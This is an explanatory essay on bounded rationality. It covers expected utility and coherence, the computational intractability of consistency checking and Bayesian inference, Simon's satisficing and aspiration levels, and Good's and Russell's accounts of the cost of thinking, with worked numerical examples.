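# Bounded rationality: what can be asked of an agent that cannot compute everything

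## What perfect rationality demands, and why no real agent can meet it

Bounded rationality is the study of good judgement and choice in people, firms, animals or machines with limited time, memory and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, introduced the term in 1957. He wanted economists to replace their model of a decision maker who works everything out with one limited to the information and brainpower that living organisms have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers many theories in economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy. These theories are linked mainly by their departure from the model Simon wanted to replace.

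That model is nicknamed *homo economicus*, or economic man. In its strongest form, this imaginary agent has complete information about its options, foresees where each of them leads, and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. Modern decision theory requires less foresight. The agent may be unsure what will happen, provided that it handles its uncertainty without error. Perfect rationality in this sense means always choosing the option that maximises expected utility given the agent's information, assuming that computation takes no time or resources.

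### Expected utility, coherence and calibration

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a bet loses €10 or wins €20, each with probability one half, and every euro counts for one unit of utility, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Declining is worth 0, so the agent should accept. If the probability of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who needs his last ten euros for the train home might assign the loss a utility of −30, which would lower the expected utility of the original bet to −5.

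Outside casinos, people are seldom told the probabilities when they choose. Someone buying a used car has to estimate for herself the chance that the gearbox is about to fail. Her estimate is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

Why should anyone maximise this particular sum? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They considered an agent who compares prospects, a prospect being a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they set conditions on the comparisons:

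- *Ordering.* The agent can rank any two prospects, or hold them equal, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
- *Continuity.* If P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- *Independence.* If P is at least as good as Q, the ranking survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

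An agent whose preferences meet these conditions ranks prospects in order of V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities and u the agent's utilities. The agent need not calculate anything, because the theorem concerns the pattern of its preferences. Preferences with that pattern are coherent.

Beliefs can be coherent too. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. A certainty gets a credence of 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Someone who gives 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain breaks these laws. So does someone who thinks a stranger is more likely to be a lawyer who cycles than to be a lawyer.

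A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes, so that about 70 per cent of the claims to which she gives 70 per cent turn out true. Coherence does not guarantee calibration. Suppose it rains one day in fifty in a desert town, and a forecaster there announces a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of none every morning. Her probabilities are coherent but badly calibrated.

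The laws of probability require an agent to give credence 1 to every truth of logic, and equal credence to any two logically equivalent statements, however long the proof that connects them. A coherent agent therefore has to know every logical consequence of what it believes. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. It rules out uncertainty about a theorem or, in an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, about a remote digit of pi.

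*Bounded Rationality* (Doyle 1998), a short survey by a computer scientist, describes ideal rationality as having a complete and consistent preference order, together with a probability measure, over all possible contingencies. Most of the difficulty comes from having to cover all of them. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in 2^30 ways, a little over a billion, and a full probability measure assigns a number to each combination.

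### Missing information and unfinished reasoning

A poker player cannot see the other players' cards, and she cannot work out exactly what they are however long she thinks. Even a perfectly rational player would have to assign probabilities to the possible hands and make the best bet given those probabilities. This kind of ignorance is not a failure of rationality, and expected utility theory is designed to handle it.

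Chess is different because nothing is hidden, yet players still lose games. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and these determine which moves are best. The minimax algorithm can find those moves in principle. It follows every line of play to the end of the game, marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its own best move. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 ways to open. After three moves each, there are more than 119 million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon pointed out that a player using this method would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

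*Homo economicus* is limited neither in what it knows about the world nor in its ability to work out what that knowledge implies. Writers who discuss human ignorance in general terms often conflate these two limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, distinguishes empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. In its extreme example, an agent could be certain of a mathematical description that singles out exactly which universe it lives in and still be unsure of most of what that description entails, because the implications are too numerous for any memory to hold.

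Missing information and limited computation also call for different remedies. Seeing an opponent's hand would help a poker player, but a chess player can already see the whole board and needs more time or a faster brain. Extra information can even hurt an agent with limited computation, because it gives the agent more to combine. Most practical decisions involve both problems. A doctor waiting for a test result lacks a fact, and once it arrives she may still be unable to weigh it properly against everything else she knows about the patient.

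People can fail to draw even conclusions that need no long calculation. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, the philosopher Cherniak (1983) imagines a man named Smith who knows that a naked flame can ignite petrol, knows that the match in his hand has a naked flame, and has no wish to die. Smith misses the one-step inference and holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Cherniak explains the lapse by the way people store what they know. Working memory holds about six items, for less than half a minute unless the person repeats them, and people can combine beliefs in an inference only when those beliefs are in working memory together. Everything else is stored in long-term memory under headings. Smith had filed matches under sources of light, so when he wanted light, he did not recall that a match could ignite petrol.

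Cherniak also gives a historical example. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops the bacteria. This case is looser than Smith's, because the missing thought was a hypothesis that did not follow logically from the two beliefs, and because connections look more obvious in hindsight. Still, Cherniak attributes both failures to ordinary memory. If he is right, people would fall short of logical omniscience even if every inference were easy.

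### How fast the work grows

Other inferences are out of reach for any agent, whatever its memory is like, because the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem. Consistency of belief is the standard example. To test whether a set of beliefs could all be true together, one can draw up a truth table, with a row for every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the elementary statements from which the beliefs are built. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Each additional statement doubles the number of rows, so ten statements require 1,024. Faster machines help little against this exponential growth, since a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more statements in the same time.

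The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Cherniak's best-known figures, from his 1986 book. With as few as 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 tredecillion items to check, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. This is the correct number of rows in a truth table for 140 beliefs, since 2^140 is about 1.4 × 10^42, but the article mistakenly calls the items "pairs of beliefs". A set of 140 beliefs contains only 140 × 139 ÷ 2 = 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check in a few weeks.

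Checking pairs of beliefs for consistency would not be enough either. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Bob has the key, that Ann does not have it, and that Bob does not have it. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but the three cannot. A set of statements can be inconsistent even when every smaller group within it is consistent, so the test has to consider all the statements together.

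To finish in twenty billion years, or about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, Cherniak's supercomputer would have to check some 2 × 10^24 rows every second. Light would cross less than a tenth of the width of a proton in the time available for each row. Such a machine is far beyond anything engineers could build, and it would still need longer than the present age of the universe to check a set of beliefs much smaller than any adult's.

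A truth table is a crude method, though, and the figure applies only to that method. Better programs skip most of the rows, and engineers use them daily to test sets of conditions on many thousands of statements. But nobody has found a method that stays quick on *every* set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* distinguishes problems that an efficient algorithm can solve in practice from intractable problems, for which no such algorithm is available. An algorithm usually counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Comparing beliefs in pairs meets this standard. Going from 140 beliefs to 280 raises the number of pairs about fourfold, to 39,060, while the truth table grows from 10^42 rows to 10^84.

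### What computer scientists have proved about probabilistic reasoning

A perfectly rational agent must avoid contradiction, revise its credences correctly as evidence comes in, and then pick the option with the highest expected utility. Artificial intelligence researchers usually store large sets of credences compactly in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each fact has a small table of probabilities and arrows from the few other facts that bear on it directly. If each of 30 yes-or-no facts depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 240 numbers instead of a billion. Inference means calculating the probability of one fact given observations of others.

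Even when a Bayesian network stores probabilities compactly, computing with them can be hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if finding one is slow. The consistency test is one of these problems, and inference is hard because it can be used to solve it. A network can imitate a truth table, with a coin toss for each elementary statement and a final fact that is true exactly when the tosses make all the beliefs true. The probability of that fact is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so a method that could always compute the probability could also always settle consistency.

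Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the answers within a fixed error is NP-hard. Simulating the network many times and counting the results works for estimating how often something happens overall, but it fails when the agent has to reason from an observation so rare that the simulation almost never produces it. All these results rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

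Choosing the best action can be intractable even when the decision is small. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers a fixed decision with a few possible states of the world, a few actions and known utilities. The agent receives a signal and knows exactly what process generated it, as a drug regulator may know how a trial and its laboratory procedures turn a drug's safety into a test result. But the agent has no ready-made table of how probable each signal is in each state. Assuming a standard conjecture close to P ≠ NP, Liu proves that no efficient rule can choose the best action after every signal from every such process unless one action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal.

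The proof encodes a counting problem in the evidence. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true in more than half the rows of its truth table, which no known method can do quickly in general. Liu constructs a signal-generating process from the formula so that, after a certain signal, the correct credences favor one action if the answer is yes and another if it is no. A rule that always chose correctly would therefore solve the counting problem. The construction needs only two possible signals, so the choice can be hard even without a large amount of data.

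Settling for less than the best helps little if the agent wants a guarantee for every signal. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the right action yields 4 while the wrong one yields 1. An agent that always takes the same action gets at least a quarter of the best available payoff. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic rule can guarantee more than a quarter after every signal. The agent can do better if it asks only for good results on average and accepts a small risk of missing them. If the number of possible signals is modest, it can run the process many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and use the counts to estimate probabilities. Cutting the tolerated shortfall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many runs.

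Theorems of this kind concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that succeeds on every instance, but Liu is explicit that they do not make every instance difficult. Structure often helps. For example, exact inference is quick when the arrows of a Bayesian network form a tree. The theorems also concern how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, so a method that is impractical in general may be usable on small problems, while a polynomial method can be too slow to use. They don't establish how often a shopper or a doctor meets a hard case, so anyone who wants to explain an ordinary mistake by computational hardness has to show that the task was hard.

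If the conjectures hold, no physical agent can satisfy the "always" in the definition of perfect rationality, even with far better hardware than a brain. Cherniak calls the general condition the "finitary predicament." As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an agent with a body and a location necessarily faces limits on the information it can take in and process.

### Describing, advising and setting a standard

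Whether this is an objection to perfect rationality depends on the theory's purpose. A descriptive theory explains or predicts how people judge and choose. A normative theory sets the standard for evaluating judgements and choices, and a prescriptive theory recommends how a particular kind of agent should judge and choose, given that standard and the agent's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Psychologists describe how children add. Peano's axioms, which imply the truths about adding and multiplying whole numbers, supply the standard of correctness. A school curriculum is prescriptive, and a good one for seven-year-olds does not consist of Peano's axioms, although those axioms still determine which of the children's answers are right.

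Perfect rationality is plainly false as a description of human beings, though economists have defended it as a useful approximation to how people behave. It fails as advice because nobody could follow it in every case. Whether it holds as a norm is harder to settle. One can argue that a standard, like Peano's axioms, may be correct even though no one works out all its consequences. Some epistemologists reply that people cannot be at fault for omitting a consistency check that no human could ever complete.

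Doyle thought a single right theory of bounded rationality unlikely, partly because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal. The main proposals weaken it at different points. Simon held that a limited agent should satisfice, which means searching until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, the threshold for good enough, and then taking that option. The statistician I. J. Good held that an agent should still maximise expected utility, but should take into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian judged the agent's program instead of its individual acts, asking whether any other program that the same machine could run would do better in its environment. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that a simple rule that ignores most of the information can be the rational one to use where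 it fits the environment. Some philosophers keep perfect rationality as the standard and judge limited agents by how closely they approximate it.

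## Simon's view: search until an option is good enough

Simon came to the subject by studying Milwaukee's recreation programme, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly, in 1934 and 1935. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they argued constantly over how much to spend on maintaining playgrounds and how much on supervising children's play. According to economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one activity to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in either. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, that they could not do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved. Instead, each official judged spending by his own idea of what a playground was for. The works official thought of it as a green space in a crowded city, while the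 recreation official thought of it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treated it as normal that no one in an organisation can grasp the whole problem. Organisations therefore replace broad aims with tangible subgoals and divide decisions among specialists. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Dearborn reported that executives who read the same business case mostly placed the problem in their own line of work. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation.

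The 1947 book mainly described what a limited agent lacks. Simon later conceded that it had treated bounded rationality as a "residual category" covering every way of falling short of omniscience. After the book, he still needed to explain how such an agent chooses.

### The 1955 model

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) keeps the usual ingredients of decision theory, but it distinguishes the alternatives that exist from those the agent considers, which may be far fewer. Simon saw no evidence that people make the calculations of a perfectly rational agent when a choice is at all complex, so he simplified the agent's task.

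Simon began by reducing payoffs to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, so anything above that counts as 1 and anything below it as 0. This boundary is the seller's aspiration level, a term Simon took from the psychology of Kurt Lewin and others.

Coarse payoffs reduce the information the agent needs. The agent first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative that can lead only to satisfactory ones. A chess player does roughly this when she picks a promising move, examines the possible replies, and drops the move if any reply makes it unsatisfactory. She needs only a good move, so she does not have to rank all the legal ones. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Eight further moves by each side would allow about 10^24 sequences, but he needed to examine fewer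 than 100. Two positions are a very small test, and the method works only if the player can recognise a winning position.

When several alternatives are satisfactory, Simon's agent examines them one at a time and takes the first that passes. When someone is selling a house, the market determines the order in which offers arrive. For chess, Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which a player examines moves, so he could not say which of several winning moves the player would choose. Not knowing the order limits what an observer can learn from choices alone, since almost any choice could have been the first satisfactory option the agent examined.

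The opposite problem is that no option may be good enough. The agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so if the search keeps failing, some available option eventually becomes acceptable. The agent can also widen the set of alternatives it considers. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search instead of lowering its aspiration level. He gave students and friends a problem whose options promised either large profits or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. Many would not limit themselves to those options and tried to invent safer ones.

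One objection is that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer more. He added that if extra money matters much less to the seller once he has enough, a two-valued payoff may approximate his real preferences well. This second reply fails for a seller to whom the additional $9,000 is important. The first is stronger, and it is consistent with the paper's appendix, in which a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. The aspiration level determines when he stops searching, but he still prefers a higher acceptable offer to a lower one.

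### The two blades of the scissors

In his 1955 paper, Simon concentrated on the agent and promised a sequel on its surroundings, which appeared in 1956 as "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later description of the argument, that fairly simple rules of choice could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment, even when the organism had several needs that it could not measure on one scale. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality.

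In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the agent's computational capacities and the other is the structure of its task. We cannot explain why a rule of choice succeeds by studying only the agent or only the task.

Suppose an animal wanders at random, inspects ten places a day and eats whatever it finds. It can survive sixty days without food, so it starves only if 600 places in a row are empty. If one place in a hundred holds food, the chance of that is 0.99^600, or about a quarter of one per cent. If only one place in a thousand holds food, the chance is 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent. The same rule is therefore safe for this animal in the first environment but not in the second. If better eyesight let the animal inspect twenty places a day, its chance of starving in the poorer environment would fall to 30 per cent.

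Simon thought evolution worked by satisficing, because survivors need only be fitter than the competitors they beat. The parallel is loose, because an agent can reach its aspiration level regardless of what others do, whereas a standard set by competitors rises whenever they improve.

### Procedural and substantive rationality

Simon later made the contrast with economics more general in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces. Once the goals are fixed, the environment alone determines what the agent should do. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which depends on what the agent knows and can compute.

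Simon's first example was the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins, minerals and calories. With known prices and foods, the problem has a correct answer, and a standard technique, linear programming, finds it. Substantive rationality concerns which diet a shopper chooses, and procedural rationality concerns how she chooses it. A shopper who finds the cheapest diet by luck has made the substantively rational choice without deliberating well. If she plans sensibly but spends slightly too much, she may still have done everything one could reasonably ask of her.

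The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. A shortest trip always exists, but with only 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes to compare. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best solution when no procedure could find it with an acceptable amount of work. He thought a theory of rationality for such a problem should identify efficient procedures for finding good routes. He was too pessimistic about this problem, because programs have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. As with tests of consistency, though, no known program is quick on every case. Simon's general claim still holds, because what we can reasonably ask of a salesman depends on the methods available to him.

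Simon had worked on a practical problem of this kind with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A factory had to set its production level each month while sales fluctuated, and holding stock or changing the workforce cost money. Computing the best plan was impractical. The four assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, which made the best decision a simple weighted sum. It also meant that the planner had to forecast only average sales, not the full probability distribution. The resulting plan was optimal for a factory with quadratic costs and, they hoped, good enough for the real one.

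Simon held that a planner can satisfice either by finding the best solution to a simplified problem or by finding an acceptable solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Satisficing in this broad sense can therefore include optimisation, as long as the planner does not claim to have found the best decision for the actual world. The philosopher David Thorstad has since drawn on Simon's shift of attention from choices to the processes that lead to them.

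### A search with numbers

Suppose someone receives offers worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and pays 0.02 for each offer she looks at. She can go on as long as she likes, and she accepts the first offer worth at least r. A share 1 − r of all offers pass this threshold, so she needs 1/(1 − r) looks on average. The offers that pass are worth (1 + r)/2 on average. Her expected net result is therefore

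(1 + r)/2 − 0.02/(1 − r).

To find the best threshold, imagine that she holds an offer worth exactly r and wonders whether to look once more. The next offer beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from looking is the product, (1 − r)²/2. At the best threshold this gain equals the cost of a look:

(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8.

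| Threshold | Average looks | Average accepted offer | Average search cost | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The best threshold yields 0.80, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 yields at least 0.75, so a searcher who gets the threshold only roughly right loses at most about 6 per cent of the best result. Outside this range, a searcher can lose more by aiming too high than by aiming too low. Someone who takes the first offer still nets 0.48, while someone who insists on 0.98 spends slightly more on searching than she gets. The risk of aiming too high is a good reason for aspirations to fall after repeated failure.

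### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

The calculation also supports an objection to Simon. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a person buying a second-hand car, for example, keeps looking until the expected gain from another inquiry no longer covers its cost. If that is all "good enough" means, the satisficer is an ordinary maximiser who takes the cost of search into account, and the aspiration level is the 0.8 in the table.

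Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper. On any day, it equals the sale price the seller can expect if he keeps the house that day and sets the best prices from then on. He can work backwards if he knows a price at which he can certainly sell on some final day, but he also needs virtually complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. With an aspiration level, he only has to compare today's offer with a number. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price and adjust it roughly in response to offers until he accepted one, without calculating probabilities.

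The difference matters when the searcher is wrong about the offers. If they actually range from 0 to 0.7, again with every value equally likely, a searcher who calculated a threshold of 0.8 from the wrong distribution and sticks to it will pay for looks forever. A cruder searcher starts at 0.8 and lowers her threshold by 0.05 after each offer she refuses. She does tolerably well in both this poorer market and the original one, without knowing which she is in. In the poorer market she nets about 0.44 on average, while the best rule for someone who knows the distribution nets about 0.53. In the original market she nets about 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the best rule.

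A defender of Stigler can answer that a proper maximiser would not stick to 0.8 either. She would assign probabilities to the different markets she might be in, revise them after each offer, and lower her threshold as bad offers accumulated. This is correct, so falling aspirations alone do not show that someone is satisficing. But the maximiser now has a harder problem than before. Simon objected to the whole approach on these grounds, because treating information as something to buy adds its costs and benefits to what the agent must calculate. Good's proposal to count the effort of thinking as well adds another quantity to estimate.

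In the 1976 paper Simon allowed that one can formally describe satisficing as optimising once the resources used in computation are counted. He also thought that in a long-run equilibrium, adaptive aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he objected that such a description leaves out how the agent would find the optimum. The example supports him on that point, though the crude searcher did well partly because 0.8 and 0.05 were sensible numbers for those two markets. If she had started at 5, she would have paid for more than eighty looks before any offer could be good enough. Simon said how aspirations move, but not exactly where they should start or how fast they should change, so the searcher has to get these from experience of similar markets.

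Simon wanted to observe people making decisions to find out whether they actually search this way. By 1978 he could cite laboratory work on problem solving and many case studies of firms. He reported that the case studies fitted his model almost uniformly, but acknowledged that nobody had a systematic way to use them as a formal test.

### Goals without a common scale

Stigler's calculation subtracts search costs from the value of an offer, which requires measuring both on one scale. Many choices have no such scale. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without knowing how much salary would make up for a worse climate. In Simon's model, such a person sets a separate aspiration level for each goal and accepts a job that reaches all of them. He treated group decisions the same way, with a threshold for each member.

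The economist Reinhard Selten worked out how these levels might change. In his aspiration adaptation theory, developed with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and restated in 1998, the agent has a level for each goal and changes one level at a time, by a fixed step. If some option meets all the levels, the agent tries to raise the level of its most urgent goal. If that would rule out every option, it tries the next most urgent. If no option meets all the levels, the agent lowers the level of the goal it has chosen to lower first. It stops when it can meet its current levels but cannot raise any of them. The order of urgency may change along the way. For example, someone who is already well paid may start to care more about a short journey to work.

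Suppose a woman can choose among four jobs:

- Job A pays €38,000, with a 20-minute journey.
- Job B pays €44,000, with a 45-minute journey.
- Job C pays €42,000, with a 35-minute journey.
- Job D pays €48,000, with a 70-minute journey.

She first asks for at least €40,000 and a journey of at most 40 minutes, and adjusts these levels in steps of €2,000 and five minutes. Job C meets both. Pay is more urgent, so she raises that level first, to €42,000, which C still meets. At €44,000 no job within 40 minutes would qualify, so she shortens the journey limit to 35 minutes instead. She can't tighten either level further, so she takes job C.

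If she had begun by asking for €46,000 and at most 60 minutes, no job would have qualified. Because the journey is the goal she relaxes, she would have extended its limit to 70 minutes, found job D, raised the pay level to €48,000 and stopped. She never needs an exchange rate between euros and minutes, but without one her choice depends on where she started, even though the jobs and her order of priorities are the same. A critic will see this as arbitrary. Selten's defender can reply that if she really has no exchange rate, there is no best job for the procedure to miss. Both jobs at least pass a minimal test, because no other job on the list is better in one respect and as good in the other.

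### Taking the worse option

Simon and Selten treat satisficing as a procedure for searching and deciding when to stop. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote proposed it as a criterion of rational choice. On his view, a person may rationally choose an option because it is good enough, even when she knows that a better one is available and just as easy to get.

Slote's examples involve no search. A man who has had a good lunch turns down an afternoon snack that he would enjoy, because he is fine as he is. The hero of a fairy tale, granted any wish, asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable, though he could as easily have asked for more. Slote thinks neither is irrational. Moderate people often decline further benefits, and Slote denies that they must do so for the sake of some hidden benefit.

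Philip Pettit, another philosopher, objected that such a person has a reason to take the better option and none to take the worse. "It is good enough" cannot be the reason, because the better option is good enough too. Critics can also redescribe the examples. The hero may think that great wealth would spoil his family, and the man who declines the snack may value self-restraint or simply not want it. In that case each has chosen what he thinks best overall. The examples support Slote only if the chooser agrees that the other option is better all things considered and still turns it down. Slote can say that reason permits this without requiring it, so the chooser needs no special reason in favour of the lesser good. Pettit's side finds that hard to accept, because it makes the chooser's own judgement that one option is better irrelevant to whether she may reject it.

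The objection does not apply to Simon's procedure. Suppose the searcher with a threshold of 0.8 receives offers of 0.85 and 0.95 at the same time. Slote's criterion allows her to take 0.85, while Simon's house seller would take the higher offer. The University of Colorado's course notes *Economic Rationality* include the principle that no one who can equally well optimise will satisfice, and Simon accepted it in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He thought people are seldom in that position, even when all the options are in front of them. Someone with twenty insurance contracts on her desk still has to read them, and she can save work by stopping at the first adequate one, but she would have no such work to save if she were choosing between two cheques.

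## The view that a rational agent counts the cost of thinking

Reading twenty insurance contracts takes an afternoon that the reader could have spent on something else. In "Rational Decisions" (1952), Good based a principle of rationality on this kind of fact. He observed that applying the rules for maximising expected utility takes time and effort, so a real agent has an interest in limiting both. On this view, thinking is one of the acts open to the agent, who should think only while the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort.

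Good later distinguished two types of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking were free. An agent with type II rationality maximises expected utility after deducting the cost of thinking, so it may rationally leave a contradiction in its beliefs if finding it would cost more than leaving it. Good was a Bayesian, so he held that a rational agent has degrees of belief and revises them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. But he used type II rationality to defend quick statistical methods that a strict Bayesian would reject.

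The main argument for the view is that expected utility theory already implies it. The expected utility of an act depends on all its consequences. Losing an afternoon is a consequence of reading the contracts, so an agent that leaves it out miscalculates the expected utility of reading them.

Savage's example of a remote digit of pi illustrates this view. Suppose a quiz offers €10 for naming the billionth digit. A blind guess succeeds one time in ten, so it is worth €1. Computing the digit would secure the €10, so the computation is worth up to €9, and anyone who pays €15 for computer time wastes money. Yet a logically omniscient agent would have nothing to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1967 draft in which Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. Savage suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

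Economists took up the idea readily. Stigler's car buyer, who pays for each inquiry, already fits it. In 2004 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that boundedly rational agents are utility maximisers once we spell out the constraints on them. Many economists would add Milton Friedman's qualification that a model can treat people *as if* they solved an optimisation problem without implying that they do. On that reading, Arrow's claim describes behaviour, whereas Good meant his principle as a recommendation.

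Violating the axioms of rational choice can be excusable if we count the time and effort that thinking takes. A woman looking for a flat might always take the cheaper of two, unless the rents differ by less than €20, in which case she takes the larger. Flat A costs €500 and has 40 square metres, flat B costs €515 and has 45, and flat C costs €530 and has 50. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so her preferences are circular. But her rule takes seconds to apply, and if the three flats are worth nearly the same to her, an hour spent working out exact trade-offs would be worth more to her than any improvement in her choice. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method of this kind may prove superior once we take the difficulty of the evaluations into account.

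### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s Russell and his colleague Eric Wefald turned the principle into a way of designing programs. Computer scientists use the word metareasoning for reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Its central quantity is the value of computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best act after the computation − value of the act now preferred − cost of the computation

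Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 or a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value is 40, so without further thought the agent takes the 50. Now suppose that thinking would reveal whether the gamble will pay. The agent would then take the 100 if it learned that the gamble pays, and the 50 if it learned that the gamble fails. If the agent thinks first, its expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. This is 20 more than it would get without thinking, so thinking is worthwhile if it costs less than 20.

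Less reliable thinking is worth less. If the agent's verdict on the gamble is right 80 per cent of the time, a favourable verdict raises the chance of winning the 100 to about 73 per cent. Before thinking, the agent can then expect 60, which is 10 more than it would get without thinking. If the verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable one raises the chance to exactly 50 per cent. The gamble is then no better than the sure 50, so thinking gains nothing, even though the agent would know more afterwards. Thinking has value only through its chance of changing the choice for the better, so it is worth little when one option is already much better than the other. If the sure payment were 95, even a perfect verdict would gain only 2.

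Ignoring costs, the value of a computation can't be negative. After thinking, the agent can still do what it would have done anyway, so it expects to do at least as well. Good proved a similar theorem for evidence in 1967. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls it Bayesian lore that one should never turn down free information, and that anyone who seems right to do so must be facing a hidden cost. For a bounded agent, that cost may be the work of making sense of the information.

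Thinking can benefit an agent only if the agent has logical uncertainty, like a chess player who can't yet tell whether a move wins. To estimate the benefit, the agent needs credences about what the thinking will reveal, and a program can get these from records of how similar calculations turned out.

### The price of delay

The cost of thinking depends on the situation as well as on the thinker. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) considered this cost for programs that help doctors make decisions. He divided the value of running such a program into two parts. The object-related value comes from better information about the medical problem, such as the likely outcomes of treatments. The inference-related value reflects how the reasoning itself burdens the doctor, who has to wait for the result and may also be worse off if she can't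 understand why the program recommends a treatment.

Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. A complete analysis picks the right one 98 per cent of the time but takes twenty minutes, while a rule of thumb is right 90 per cent of the time and takes one minute. In an intensive-care unit, where each minute of delay might reduce the value of treatment by 1, the complete analysis has an expected value of 78 and the rule of thumb 89. In a pathology laboratory, where each minute might reduce it by 0.01, the complete analysis has an expected value of 97.8 and the rule of thumb just under 90. The rule of thumb is equally accurate in both places, but it is the better choice only in the intensive-care unit. Horvitz wrote that a shortage of time can lead even devout Bayesians to use heuristics, by which he meant strategies whose performance is uncertain.

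He also thought computer scientists focused too much on how long a method takes to finish. A doctor under pressure would rather have a method that improves its answer step by step, so she has something to act on whenever she has to stop. With such a method, the program can keep comparing the expected improvement from another minute of computing with the loss from the delay.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

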